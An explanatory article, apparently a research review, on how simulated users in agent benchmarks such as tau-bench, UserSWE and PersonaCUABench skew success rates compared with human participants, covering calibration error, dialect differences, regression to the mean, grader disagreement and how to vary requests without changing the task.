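Each of the four behavioural scores averages several measures. If a measure has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

Equal values score 100. For GPT-4o's short messages, the score is 100 × 2 × 1.0 / (1.0 + 29.0), or about 7. Its politeness score is about 48. The index shows the size of a difference but not its direction, so a simulator that is twice as polite as people gets the same score as one that is half as polite.

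Outcome calibration depends on the calibration error. The researchers sort tasks into groups of similar difficulty. In each group b, they take the absolute difference between the agent's success rates with the simulator, s_b, and with people, h_b. They then weight the differences by w_b, the group's share of all tasks:

calibration error = Σ w_b |s_b − h_b|

If a simulator overstates the success rate by 10 points on easy tasks and understates it by 10 points on hard ones, the average success rate may be exactly right, but the calibration error is 10 points. The index uses 100 minus this error. The evaluation score similarly subtracts the average difference between the simulator's survey answers and people's. GPT-5.1, for instance, rated the agent's overall performance higher than people did by 18% of the scale.

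The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared the groups of participants with one another. A simulator can have a high index and still give an inaccurate success rate.

| Compared with people | Style score | Calibration error (points) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 87.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 17.2 | 73.5 |
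| Qwen3-235B | 60.8 | 11.7 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.4 | 8.6 | 61.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 8.1 | 60.3 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote much less like a person than DeepSeek-V3.1, yet its calibration error was as low as that between groups of people. This weakens the researchers' explanation that politeness and cooperation create an "easy mode" for the agent. They didn't vary one behaviour at a time, so they can't tell which differences affect success.

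They found the same in a small experiment that told GPT-5-mini to reveal facts gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. Its politeness and early disclosure moved closer to people's, but its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. A more natural-sounding simulated customer may not give a more accurate success rate, so anyone who only wants an accurate rate should check it directly against results with people.

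### Simulators trained to imitate users

Four of the 31 models were specially trained to imitate users or write like people, and the agent succeeded less often with each of them than with the human participants (63.6%). Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the four models' limited ability to follow the complex instructions of a τ-bench role, so the lower success may not mean that they are more demanding than the participants. UserLM-8b, for example, sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. All four also scored low on the index, between 46.9 and 67.2.

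*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) interprets low success differently. It describes UserLM-8b, a model trained on about 344,000 WildChat conversations to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's. When UserLM-8b played a user with coding and maths problems, GPT-4o scored 57.4% as the assistant, compared with 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user. The paper presents the lower figure as the more realistic estimate, because UserLM-8b phrases requests indirectly, as people do.

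That may be true of coding and maths, but they had no success rate with people on the same problems, so 57.4% could be too low. τ-bench does have a success rate with people, and the rate with UserLM-8b is lower. The τ-bench tasks also suit UserLM-8b badly, because Naous and colleagues trained it to work from a general statement of what the user wants, whereas a τ-bench instruction is full of order numbers, preferences and fallback options that the customer must get right. The success rate alone doesn't show whether a simulator lowered it by being realistic or by playing the part badly.

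### Eighteen tasks in four countries

The other experiment used an older agent, fewer tasks and a wider range of people. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant completed four retail tasks from τ-bench with an agent built on GPT-4o.

The researchers chose 18 tasks to cover the whole range of difficulty. They ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks for each possible number of successful runs, from zero to five. This selection set the average simulated success rate on these tasks at 50.0%.

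They also removed names and personality from the instructions. For example, "Yusuf Rossi" became "User b63", and the description of him as "detail-oriented" was deleted. Every customer, human or simulated, had to start by greeting the agent and giving an email address, so any difference in success came from what customers wrote after that first line. By contrast, participants in Zhou and colleagues' experiment wrote their own opening messages.

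The agent's success rate with US participants was 45.2%, 4.8 points lower than with the simulator. The calibration error was much larger, at 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on the hardest tasks, which it had never passed with the simulator. It succeeded with only 39.0% of people on tasks it had passed three times out of five with the simulator. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated customers understate success on the hardest tasks and overstate it on moderately difficult ones.

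### How much of the pattern is regression to the mean

The difficulty labels came from only five runs, so luck affected them. An agent with a 20% chance of passing a task will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). The task then goes into the 0% group, although the agent would sometimes pass it in new runs, even with the same simulator. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which results picked for being extreme tend to be less extreme the next time.

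A simple model shows how large the effect could be. It assumes that the true success rates of the tasks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If the agent passed a task k times out of five, its expected success rate on that task in a new run is then (k + 1)/7.

| Passes in five simulated runs | Simulated rate | Expected in new simulated runs | With US participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% | 30.8% |
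| 3 | 60% | 57% | 39.0% |

Under this assumption, regression to the mean accounts for nearly half of the surprise on the hardest tasks. It probably accounts for more, because GPT-4o passed about 68% of all retail tasks when it also played the customer, so a task that failed five times was more likely to have been unlucky. But regression explains almost none of the drop on the moderate tasks. The evidence for that drop is weak because the group contains only three tasks, and one that nearly always failed with people would be enough to bring the average down to 39%.

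The same model gives an expected calibration error of 8.6 points between the original five runs and new runs with the same simulator. More than half of the 15.1 points could therefore arise even if the simulator behaved exactly like a person. This problem affects Zhou and colleagues' labels much less, because they averaged each task's success over all 31 simulators.

Seshadri and colleagues reran the 18 tasks, but only with altered prompts. When they told the simulator to be less polite, 11 tasks moved to a different difficulty group and overall success fell to 46.7%. When they gave it a typical name and a city from one of three countries, success was 55.6% for India, 51.1% for Kenya and 47.8% for Nigeria. The four reruns average 50.3%, so the selection of tasks doesn't seem to have distorted the overall simulated rate. But their success rates differ by up to 9 points, nearly twice the gap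 between the original simulator and US participants.

### Differences between speakers

In the US, White participants who said they mostly used Standard American English succeeded in 50.6% of their tasks. Black participants who said they mostly used African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, succeeded in 39.4%. After the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were still about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English.

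| Age | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 |

Most of these groups had about 40 people, but the oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22, so the size of the last difference is uncertain.

The 50.0% success rate with the simulator almost matches the rate for one dialect and is more than 10 points too high for the other. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first dialect and 20.3 for the second. Regression to the mean can't explain the difference between the dialects, because both groups worked from the same tasks and difficulty labels.

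It is less clear that dialect itself was the cause. Seshadri and colleagues selected participants by race and self-reported dialect together, so the study can't separate their effects, and the groups may have differed in other ways. They also didn't report how much dialect people used in the chat. With African American Vernacular English speakers, the agent more often made the error of choosing the right action but filling in a wrong detail (39.0% of conversations against 25.2%). It may have misread their messages, or they may have given it different details. Testing the agent on the same messages written in both dialects would help distinguish these explanations.

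Among participants aged 18 to 34 in other countries, the success rate was 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

### The limits of playing a customer

The participants in both experiments wanted to complete a paid study, not return an air purifier, so their success rate could be higher or lower than that of real customers.

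It could be too low because people make mistakes when they run an errand for someone else. One of the moderate tasks asks the customer to exchange a skateboard for a shorter bamboo one, choosing the most expensive after hearing all the options and prices, and also to exchange a garden hose for the type in a recent order. A participant could easily forget the hose, which someone who had really bought the wrong one would probably remember.

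Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator, and judged who was responsible.

| Responsible for the failure | With people | With the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | 62.2% | 40.0% |
| Agent | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Both | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Other | 2.2% | 8.9% |

Multiplying these shares by the overall failure rates shows that the agent was wholly or partly at fault in about 20% of all conversations with people (35.6% of the 54.8% that failed) and about 26% of those with the simulator. The samples are too small to establish that the agent made fewer mistakes with people, but the result suggests that the lower success rate came mostly from what participants did. Real customers also leave things out and misunderstand questions, but nobody knows whether they do so as often as people following a script.

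The human success rate could also be too high. Participants had every fact they needed on the screen, and they had a reason to finish. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, argues that people with an assigned goal can't show how real customers lose interest, because the goal was never theirs. Chen used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were mostly parents looking on behalf of their adult children, and 793 of the conversations ended in a payment. At several points in a sample of the conversations, a simulator wrote the customer's next message, and a language model classified both that message and the real one.

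The simulator came close to matching customers who eventually paid. Among customers who didn't pay, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked about the price. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest corrected the average level of resistance but made it too reluctant when it played customers who bought.

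It is easier to walk away from a sales pitch than from a wrong order, so Chen's percentages don't apply directly to customer service. But some real customers would surely give up after the agent failed twice to find their account. Those conversations would count as failures in practice, and the experiments with paid participants probably include too few of them.

### When the customer and the grader disagree

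All of these success rates come from τ-bench's automatic grader. Zhou and colleagues also asked the participants whether the agent had completed the task. Participants called the agent successful in 70.6% of the runs that the grader failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the runs that it passed. They were therefore about as likely to report success after a failed run as after a passed one.

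Some of this disagreement is harmless. The agent should sometimes refuse a request, as when company policy forbids a refund, and the survey had a separate answer for such cases. The grader had passed 81% of the runs with that answer, and it was right to pass an agent that followed the policy, even if the customer got no refund.

In other cases, either the customer or the grader could be wrong. Customers can't see the database, so they may not notice that the agent changed the wrong item, and they don't know every rule the agent must follow. The grader, however, will fail a run in which the customer happily settled for another product. Some expected results are also mistaken, as in the airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues left out.

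*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reported a similar disagreement in another experiment with people. In it, 36 participants held 239 chats about 30 tasks from τ²-bench with two versions of an agent. The researchers revealed each instruction piece by piece during the chat to stop participants from reading it all out at once. The grader passed 29.5% of the runs with one version and 36.4% with the other, while participants thought the task was complete in 56.0% and 62.6%.

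In Zhou and colleagues' data, by contrast, the two averages are close. Participants called at most about 68% of runs successful, compared with the grader's 63.6%. The participants and the grader disagreed mostly about which runs had succeeded rather than how many.

Using the same grader for people and simulators removes some of the grading error from the comparison, since a task with a wrong expected result lowers both rates. But if people accept reasonable alternatives more readily than simulators do, the agent would lose points with people for conversations that ended well, and part of the 14-point gap would reflect the strictness of the grader.

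### The direction and size of the error

In both experiments, the agent's average success was lower with people than with the main simulator or most of the simulators. The size of the difference depended heavily on which simulator was used and which people took part.

| Comparison | With people | With the simulator | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, highest simulated rate | 63.6% | 77.8% | 14.2 |
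| Seshadri and colleagues, all US participants | 45.2% | 50.0% | 4.8 |
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 50.0% | −0.6 |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 50.0% | 10.6 |

The success rates in the two experiments aren't comparable, because Seshadri and colleagues used a weaker agent and deliberately included as many hard tasks as easy ones. The overstatements are easier to compare, but 14.2 points is the largest among many simulators, while 4.8 points comes from a single simulator that the researchers chose in advance. The scripted first line may also have reduced the 4.8-point overstatement, because it prevented simulated customers from giving all their details at the start.

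The experiments conflict on whether simulated customers make the hardest tasks look too hard. Only Seshadri and colleagues report this effect, and regression to the mean may explain much of it. There is better evidence that simulated customers overstate the average, since this appeared with two agents and two sets of participants.

Replacing one simulator with another can change scores as much as replacing simulators with people. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks, Seshadri and colleagues measured a success rate of 67.0% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer and 75.9% when Claude 4.5 Sonnet did. They couldn't tell whether the newer model was better at the role or had seen the public tasks in training. Either way, subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct every τ-bench score, because the right correction depends on which model played the customer.

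## Experiments that change the simulated user

Studies with human participants are slow and expensive, so researchers more often keep the agent and the tasks the same and change the language model that plays the user, or how it behaves. These experiments can show how much an agent's score depends on the user and which kinds of user behaviour affect it, but they can't show which simulated user is closest to a real one.

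### Seven models playing the same customers

In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) ran a GPT-5.5 agent on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family: 114 in telecom, 50 in airline, 114 in retail and 97 in banking. Seven models took turns playing the customer. The table shows the agent's success rate with each model and, in the last column, how well that model followed its instructions as a customer.

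| Simulated customer | Telecom | Airline | Retail | Banking | Average | User Fidelity Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.5% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 45.4% | 79.6% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.7% | 88.0% | 85.1% | 45.8% | 78.4% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 89.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 44.3% | 77.9% | 61.2% |
| Gemma-31B | 91.2% | 84.0% | 76.3% | 43.3% | 73.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemma-26B | 83.3% | 88.0% | 72.8% | 43.8% | 72.0% | 75.9% |
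| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.7% | 80.0% | 71.9% | 41.2% | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89.5% | 64.0% | 58.8% | 45.4% | 64.4% | 59.9% |

The same agent averaged between 64.4% and 79.6%, depending on which of the seven simulators played the user. That 15.2-point difference is too large to be chance, but half of it comes from one simulator, GPT-5.4-mini. With the other six, the agent's averages differ by at most 7.6 points. The evidence that those six simulators differ is much weaker, because each played each task only once and chance alone could produce a gap of as much as 5 points among six identical simulators.

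The choice of customer mattered most in retail, where the rates differ by almost 30 points, and least in banking, where they differ by less than 5. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) also found a small effect. Its 50 tasks imitate work at a payments company. The agent has to find the relevant rules in 789 documents, while a simulated customer answers its questions and approves payments. An agent built on Qwen3.8-27B passed between 30.7% and 36.0% of its runs, depending on which of four models played the customer.

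Zhao and colleagues conclude that the choice of simulator has little effect on the agent's performance. Each of the four rates comes from 150 runs and has a margin of error of up to about 7.5 points. The simulators may be equivalent, but the experiment could also have missed a real difference of several points.

All four models followed the same detailed rules. The customer reveals a fact only when the agent asks about it or proposes something that makes it relevant, carries out one requested action at a time, and reports the result before doing anything else. The simulator broke an earlier, looser version of these rules on 4 of the 50 tasks and the final version on none. Strict rules leave a model little room to behave differently, which may partly explain why swapping models changed so little.

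### Passes in which the customer broke the rules

A simulated customer can make a mistake without causing the agent to fail. To count such mistakes, Jain and Sandhu had Claude Opus 4.8 turn each customer's instructions into four to eight yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the customer waited to be asked for a detail. A second model checked the criteria, and Claude then applied them to every conversation. If f_i is 1 when the customer in run i meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, then over N runs:

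User Fidelity Score = (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_N) / N

A customer who meets five of six criteria scores 0 for that run. In 24.4% of the runs that the agent passed, the customer had broken at least one rule. In one telecom run that the agent passed, Gemma-26B, playing the customer, told the agent that it was switching off the phone's airplane mode but never did so.

These faults would not have shown up in the success rates. The agent passed 94.7% of the telecom tasks whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini simulated the user, but Claude followed its instructions in 47.4% of those runs and GPT-4.1-mini in 73.7%.

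The User Fidelity Score measures how well the simulated user follows its instructions, not how closely it resembles a real person. A real caller, for example, may well give a phone number before anyone asks for it. The judge also missed some faults. A separate check found 54 telecom runs in which the simulated customer skipped a required action on the phone, and the judge had passed 23 of those runs on every criterion. One researcher reviewed only a small sample of the judge's decisions, so nobody knows how often the judge found faults that weren't there.

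### Whether early disclosure makes a task easier

The most common fault was giving the agent information too soon. One customer opened with a name and a phone number, so the agent didn't have to ask for them. Zhou and colleagues had seen simulated customers give details earlier than people do, and suspected that this made the tasks easier.

Jain and Sandhu's data don't clearly support that suspicion. For each simulator and type of task, they compared runs in which the customer disclosed facts early with runs in which it didn't. The agent's success rate was 4.3 points lower on average with early disclosure, but the median difference was 3.3 points in favor of early disclosure. The agent did have less work to do in successful runs with early disclosure, making 1.06 fewer tool calls and asking 0.26 fewer questions. By contrast, when the customer abandoned or changed the goal, which happened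 much less often, the success rate fell by 51.5 points.

This comparison is observational. A simulator might disclose facts too early mostly on tasks with long instructions, and those tasks might be harder, which could hide a real advantage from early disclosure. With only one run per task, Jain and Sandhu could not compare the same simulator on the same task with and without the fault. The difference in tool calls could also partly reflect differences between the tasks.

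Zhao and colleagues directly tested the effect of disclosure on an agent built on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Its success rate was 43.3% when the customer revealed facts in response to the agent, and 70.0% when the opening message contained everything the customer knew. Giving the agent the right company documents instead raised success only to 50.0%. The opening with all the facts also removed the simulated customer, so part of the 26.7-point gain may come from avoiding harm done by the conversation itself.

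What the customer disclosed may explain the difference between the two results. An agent will ask for a caller's name and phone number anyway, because it needs them to find the account. But it may never ask whether the customer has a limit on bank charges. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tasks that limit is $75, and a payment that exceeds it fails the task. Volunteering a fact should raise success mainly when the agent would otherwise have missed it. RealSWE found something similar for coding, where a description of the desired behaviour helped much more than details of the environment.

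For the agents in BizAgentBench, then, what the customer reveals unprompted mattered far more than which model played the customer.

### Users who are vague or wrong about the cause

Wu and colleagues tested whether the usual simulated user, who describes the symptom clearly and is right about its cause, makes coding agents look more capable than they are. Four agents attempted the 50 single-bug tasks in UserSWE with a user who stayed clear and correct, and again with one whose manner changed from turn to turn, as it does in real sessions.

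They scored both with a length-discounted pass rate, which rewards an agent for finishing early. Let K be the number of turns allowed and k the number used, where a turn in which the agent leaves the code unchanged counts as half. The score for a task is

(K + 1 − k) / K if the agent passes, and 0 if it fails.

These tasks allow five turns. An agent that passes in the first turn scores 1, one that passes in the third scores 0.6, and one that needs all five scores 0.2.

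| Agent | Clear and correct user | Changing user | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.688 | 0.668 | −0.020 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.656 | 0.580 | −0.076 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.628 | 0.562 | −0.066 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.428 | 0.470 | +0.042 |

Three agents did worse with the changing user and one did better, for an average change of −0.030. Wu and colleagues give no margins of error for these differences, but their intervals for the agents' scores on all 72 tasks allow a rough estimate. If an agent's scores with the two users have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, the margin of error on each difference is about 0.1, larger than any of the changes. The experiment is weak evidence that an ideal user makes the benchmark easier, and it doesn't establish this for any of the four agents.

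A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean that the agent solved fewer tasks. GPT-6 Astra took 0.38 more turns on average with the changing user. On a scale of five turns, that delay alone would lower the score by 0.38 / 5 = 0.076, which is its entire drop.

Wu and colleagues also compared scores on tasks that open with a clear symptom and tasks that open with a vague one. Ten of the eleven agents scored higher on the clear tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the largest gap, 0.268. But the 55 clear tasks and the 17 vague ones involve different bugs. The exception, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 0.088 lower on the clear tasks, even though it did better with the clear user when the tasks stayed the same. Differences in difficulty between the two sets could easily produce this reversal.

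### What follow-up turns add

The plain success rates in UserSWE show how much an agent gains when the user keeps replying. The table gives the share of all 72 tasks solved within a given number of turns.

| Agent | 1 turn | 2 turns | 3 turns | 5 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 47.2% | 62.5% | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 56.9% | 66.7% | 79.2% | 80.6% |
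| Grok 4.6 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 58.3% | 76.4% | 80.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.5% | 38.9% | 55.6% | 77.8% | 81.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.1% | 27.8% | 36.1% | 51.4% | 56.9% |

Claude Fable 5.1 leads after one turn, Claude Opus 5 from the second turn to the sixth, and GPT-6 Astra after the eighth. Astra's final lead over Opus and Grok is a single task, so the order at the end could easily be chance. The changes in the gaps are more informative, because they show that a first answer is a poor guide to how well an agent uses what the user tells it next. Fable solved 14 more tasks than Astra in the first turn but ended 4 behind, and Kimi K3 began ahead of Astra but ended 25 points below it.

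A test that ended after the first turn would count 54 of the 72 tasks as failures for Opus, which went on to solve 40 of them. Such a test understates how useful the agent is to a user who is willing to reply. This is the negative conversation effect from the earlier invented example.

Two features of UserSWE exaggerate the rise. In 22 of the tasks, the user mentions a second bug only after the agent has fixed the first, so no agent could finish in one turn. Without those tasks, Opus's first-turn rate is 18 of 50, or 36%. The simulated user also sees the results of the hidden tests before replying, so it can always name something that still fails. A real user might miss the fault and accept the patch.

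The first turn is also a harder test than an ordinary benchmark, because the opening message leaves facts out. Wu and colleagues ran the four leading agents on 42 other tasks with the usual single request. Fable solved 78.6%, Opus 64.3%, Astra 61.9% and Grok 59.5%. The last three scored higher by the end of their UserSWE conversations. This makes it plausible that an ordinary benchmark score can understate how well an agent does with users who stay and reply, but the tasks differ, so it doesn't prove that conversation beats a complete request.

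### The same facts spread over several turns

Language models can also do worse when they receive the facts gradually. When Laban and Hayashi revealed at most one fact per turn, average success fell from 90% to 65%. They used 600 instructions of six kinds, including writing code, querying databases and choosing tool calls, and ran each one ten times with 15 models. The average loss was 39% of the original score, which is more than the fall from 90% to 65% implies because it averages the percentage losses over all six kinds of task, two of which have much lower scores.

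A further test with GPT-4o on four of the six kinds helps to separate missing information from the harm done by the conversation itself.

| What GPT-4o received | Average success |
|---|---|
| The complete instruction | 93.0% |
| All the facts as a list, in one message | 90.9% |
| One fact per turn | 59.1% |
| One fact per turn, with earlier facts repeated each time | 65.3% |
| One fact per turn, then a final message with all the facts | 76.6% |

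In the last row, the final message contains everything in the list, yet success is 14.3 points lower than with the list alone. The only difference is the conversation before that message. Laban and Hayashi found that models tend to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely too much on their first attempt. The true harm may be larger than 14.3 points, because the conversation gave the model several tries and a correct answer at any turn counted as a success.

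The models mostly became less consistent, so the same conversation could succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The score in a model's best runs (its 90th percentile) fell by 16% on average, while the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled.

Laban and Hayashi acknowledge that splitting an instruction into its smallest pieces is artificial, but in a smaller test with two models, splitting it in two was enough to cause the problem. They also suspect that models do worse in real conversations, because their simulated user always supplied every necessary fact eventually. However, these models could not search a project for a missing fact as a coding agent can, and the user didn't point out mistakes. UserSWE's agents had both advantages, which may explain why later turns helped them so much.

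Newer models have improved only a little. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test and found a drop of 33%, although some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Training on gradual requests can remove much of the problem. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), models lost at least 31% before this training, which recovered 75% to 100% of that loss.

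The loss is smaller when a model can look things up. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 factual questions into clues and gave them to ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, with seven ways of searching a document collection. Scores fell by 11.7% on average when each search used all of the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest one. With some search methods, much of the loss appeared as soon as they reworded the question as a list of clues, before spreading it over several turns. The search relied on the user's words, so new wording brought back different documents. Rewording had almost no effect in RealSWE, but an agent that searches with the customer's phrases may be more sensitive to it.

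*ToolTurns* (2026) compares requests at different points in a dialogue. Agents scored 2 to 16 points higher on opening requests than on second follow-ups. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 74.7% to 68.6%. The follow-ups are different requests from the opening ones, and the grading model had no access to the agent's earlier tool results, so it may have rejected answers that correctly reused them. The paper acknowledges that the drop doesn't isolate the effect of conversation.

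### Questions that make matters worse

If sparse requests cause failures, an agent could ask for what is missing, but whether that helps depends on the answer it gets. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with agents that operate a web browser, using 74 tasks such as comparing products or hiring a freelancer. GPT-5.6-terra played a range of characters, including domain experts and retired people. It rewrote each request in the character's own words and answered the agent's questions as that character.

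Nine agents met an average of 68.9% of the original tasks' requirements when given the original requests and 44.1% when given the characters' requests. Part of this drop comes from a change in the task. Some characters asked to see a draft first, and the agent rightly stopped before sending anything, but the grader still required a sent message. This happened in 40% of the runs that lost points on tasks requiring an action, and in 11.2% of all runs that lost points. In another 17.1% of all runs that lost points, the agent missed only requirements that the character had never mentioned. In most of the rest, the agent attempted what the character had asked for but got something wrong.

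Agents seldom asked questions when the task was to find information. GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0% of those runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while the other seven agents asked in fewer than 5%. Agents asked more often before taking an action, with rates ranging from 2.8% for Grok 4.6 to 53.5% for Astra. Only 24% of the 609 questions concerned a requirement that the character had left out, and more than half were about something the character had already said.

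Li and colleagues found that 78% of the answers added details absent from the original task and 9% contradicted it. In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four characters said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, so all four runs failed. When given the original request, the agent asked no questions and passed.

Li and colleagues then required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. Its average completion with the characters' requests barely changed, from 43.4% to 42.1%. With the original requests for actions, which were already complete, it fell from 58.3% to 47.2%. Five tasks went from pass to fail and one from fail to pass. These are too few to measure the size of the effect, but in all five new failures the simulated user had answered with a condition that wasn't in the task, and the agent followed it.

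Asking the simulated user questions helped the coding agent in Dialogue-SWEBench, where the user could answer from the full issue. PersonaCUABench also gave its simulated users the original task, but instructed them to answer plausibly whenever the task didn't settle a question. Such an answer can change the task without changing the grader, so an agent that asks a sensible question can score lower than one that guesses.

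## How to vary the request without changing the task

In PersonaCUABench, some simulated users gave answers that contradicted the original task, so an agent could fail by doing what the user asked. A lower score after a change of request tells us something about the agent only if the new request can still lead to the result the grader checks. A task-preserving variant meets this condition by keeping four things the same:

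- the starting state;
- the goal, or the result the user wants;
- the grader;
- the agent's access to every fact that determines the result, whether in the request, in the files or from the user.

The wording of the request, the order of its facts and the user's manner can all vary. The user can even be wrong about the cause of a bug, as long as they correctly describe the result they want.

### A bug in an order export

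In an invented example, a shop's program exports its orders to a spreadsheet. The export crashes if an order hasn't shipped, because the code tries to format a shipping date that doesn't exist. The maintainers' fix keeps the order in the spreadsheet and leaves its shipping date blank.

The grader has two hidden tests. The unshipped-order test exports three orders, one of which hasn't shipped, and checks that the file has three rows, one with a blank date. It fails on the old code and passes with the fix. The regression test exports three shipped orders and checks that the file is the same as before the fix, so it passes on both versions.

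| Version | Request |
|---|---|
| Full issue | The CSV export crashes when an order has not shipped. It stops with `AttributeError: 'NoneType' object has no attribute 'strftime'`. Unshipped orders should stay in the file with the shipping date left blank. To reproduce, create an order without a shipping date and export the list. Python 3.12. |
| Same facts, reworded | Fix the CSV export, it blows up if an order hasn't shipped. Dies with `AttributeError: 'NoneType' object has no attribute 'strftime'`. Keep unshipped orders in the file and just leave the shipping date blank. Make an order with no shipping date and export the list to see it. Python 3.12. |
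| Sparse | Fix the CSV export, it blows up if an order hasn't shipped. Dies with `AttributeError: 'NoneType' object has no attribute 'strftime'`. |

The reworded request is safe because it contains every fact in the issue. The sparse request omits the Python version and the steps to reproduce the crash, which the agent can work out by running the program. It also omits what the file should contain. An agent could stop the crash by leaving out unshipped orders, since a shipping report might well list only shipped ones, but the file would then have two rows and fail the unshipped-order test.

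### Whether the agent can recover a missing fact

If another export in the same program leaves missing dates blank, the agent can find that code and follow it. If a simulated user knows the full issue, the agent can ask the user. The agent can recover the fact in both situations, so a failure counts against the agent.

With no similar code and nobody to ask, the agent can't recover the missing fact and has to guess, and the grader rejects one of two reasonable guesses. A lower success rate then doesn't show that the agent is weaker. Whether it shows that users get worse results depends on what they wanted. Leaving unshipped orders out of the file is a real problem for a user who needed them, but if the user would have accepted either file, the grader has recorded a false failure.

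Dialogue-SWEBench contains examples of both kinds of recovery. In one task, the user asks for Django's Avg and Sum functions to support the DISTINCT keyword. The agent saw that a related function, Count, already supported it, and added the same support to Avg and Sum without asking the user anything. In another task, the user only asks for help with the `real_apps` argument. One agent assumed that callers would always pass the right type of value, and the user's reply did not correct it. When another agent proposed converting other types, the user explained that the code should check the type and reject anything else. Of these two agents, only the second produced a correct patch.

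King and Flanigan also ran a sample of 50 tasks in which every question got the reply that the user was not available. Success rates fell by 10 to 28 percentage points across four models, including a drop from 68% to 40% for GPT-5-mini. The tasks GPT-5-mini still solved show that the files, or its memory of the public fix, often supplied what the request left out. An agent can overlook a clue, so a failure doesn't prove that the missing facts were unrecoverable.

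In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) present FeatureLoop, a benchmark of 61 tasks in which a user keeps adding requirements to a feature. They labelled 147 groups of later requirements according to whether an agent could have anticipated them. Earlier requests pointed towards 42 of the groups, but the exact behaviour was clear enough to build early at little risk in only 16. Another 85 depended on new information from the user or on a discovery that nobody could have made earlier. Requirements are probably harder to anticipate for a growing feature than for a bug fix, so these proportions shouldn't be applied to SWE-bench.

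### Cutting an issue down to what users write

Kim and colleagues built RealSWE's requests by sorting the text of GitHub issues before rewriting it. GPT-5.4 first removed leftovers of GitHub's issue form, such as headings, because people often type the wrong thing under a heading, and the model might then sort by heading instead of content. It then assigned each remaining line, unchanged, to one field, such as the problem or the desired behaviour. It kept blocks of code and error traces whole and put anything that fitted no other field under additional information.

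The model then rewrote each field as a user might type it, leaving technical text such as code and error messages unchanged. Once a task is in this form, researchers can combine any of its fields into a request. The sparse version of the export bug above contains only the problem field.

Sorting by line can fail when one line contains two kinds of information. If the issue had said that the export "crashes instead of leaving the date blank", the whole line would probably have gone into the problem field, and the sparse request would have kept the fact that the date should be blank. Some of RealSWE's sparse requests may therefore contain information they were supposed to omit.

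Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, audited all 403 candidate tasks. It checked the sorting (whether each piece of text was in a suitable field) and the rewriting (whether the information, the meaning and the technical text were preserved). Kim and colleagues removed 22 tasks, all of which had failed the sorting check but passed the rewriting check. On a sample that two people had also scored, the model matched their verdicts 97% of the time for sorting and 99% for rewriting.

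This audit is good evidence that the reworded requests preserve the task, but it doesn't show that the sparse ones do. Kim and colleagues don't report checking whether anyone could work out the expected result from a sparse request. In RealSWE, the agent has no user to ask, so it can recover a missing fact only by inferring it from the request and the project.

The published examples suggest that requests vary in how clearly they specify the right result. One request is to stop a selection tool in Matplotlib, a charting library, from stretching the axis to include zero, so the right result is obvious. But the glossary request mentioned earlier, for the documentation tool Sphinx, doesn't specify whether the tool should treat terms that differ only in capitalization as two terms or quietly merge them. An agent might find the answer in the code, or it might pick the reading that fails the tests.

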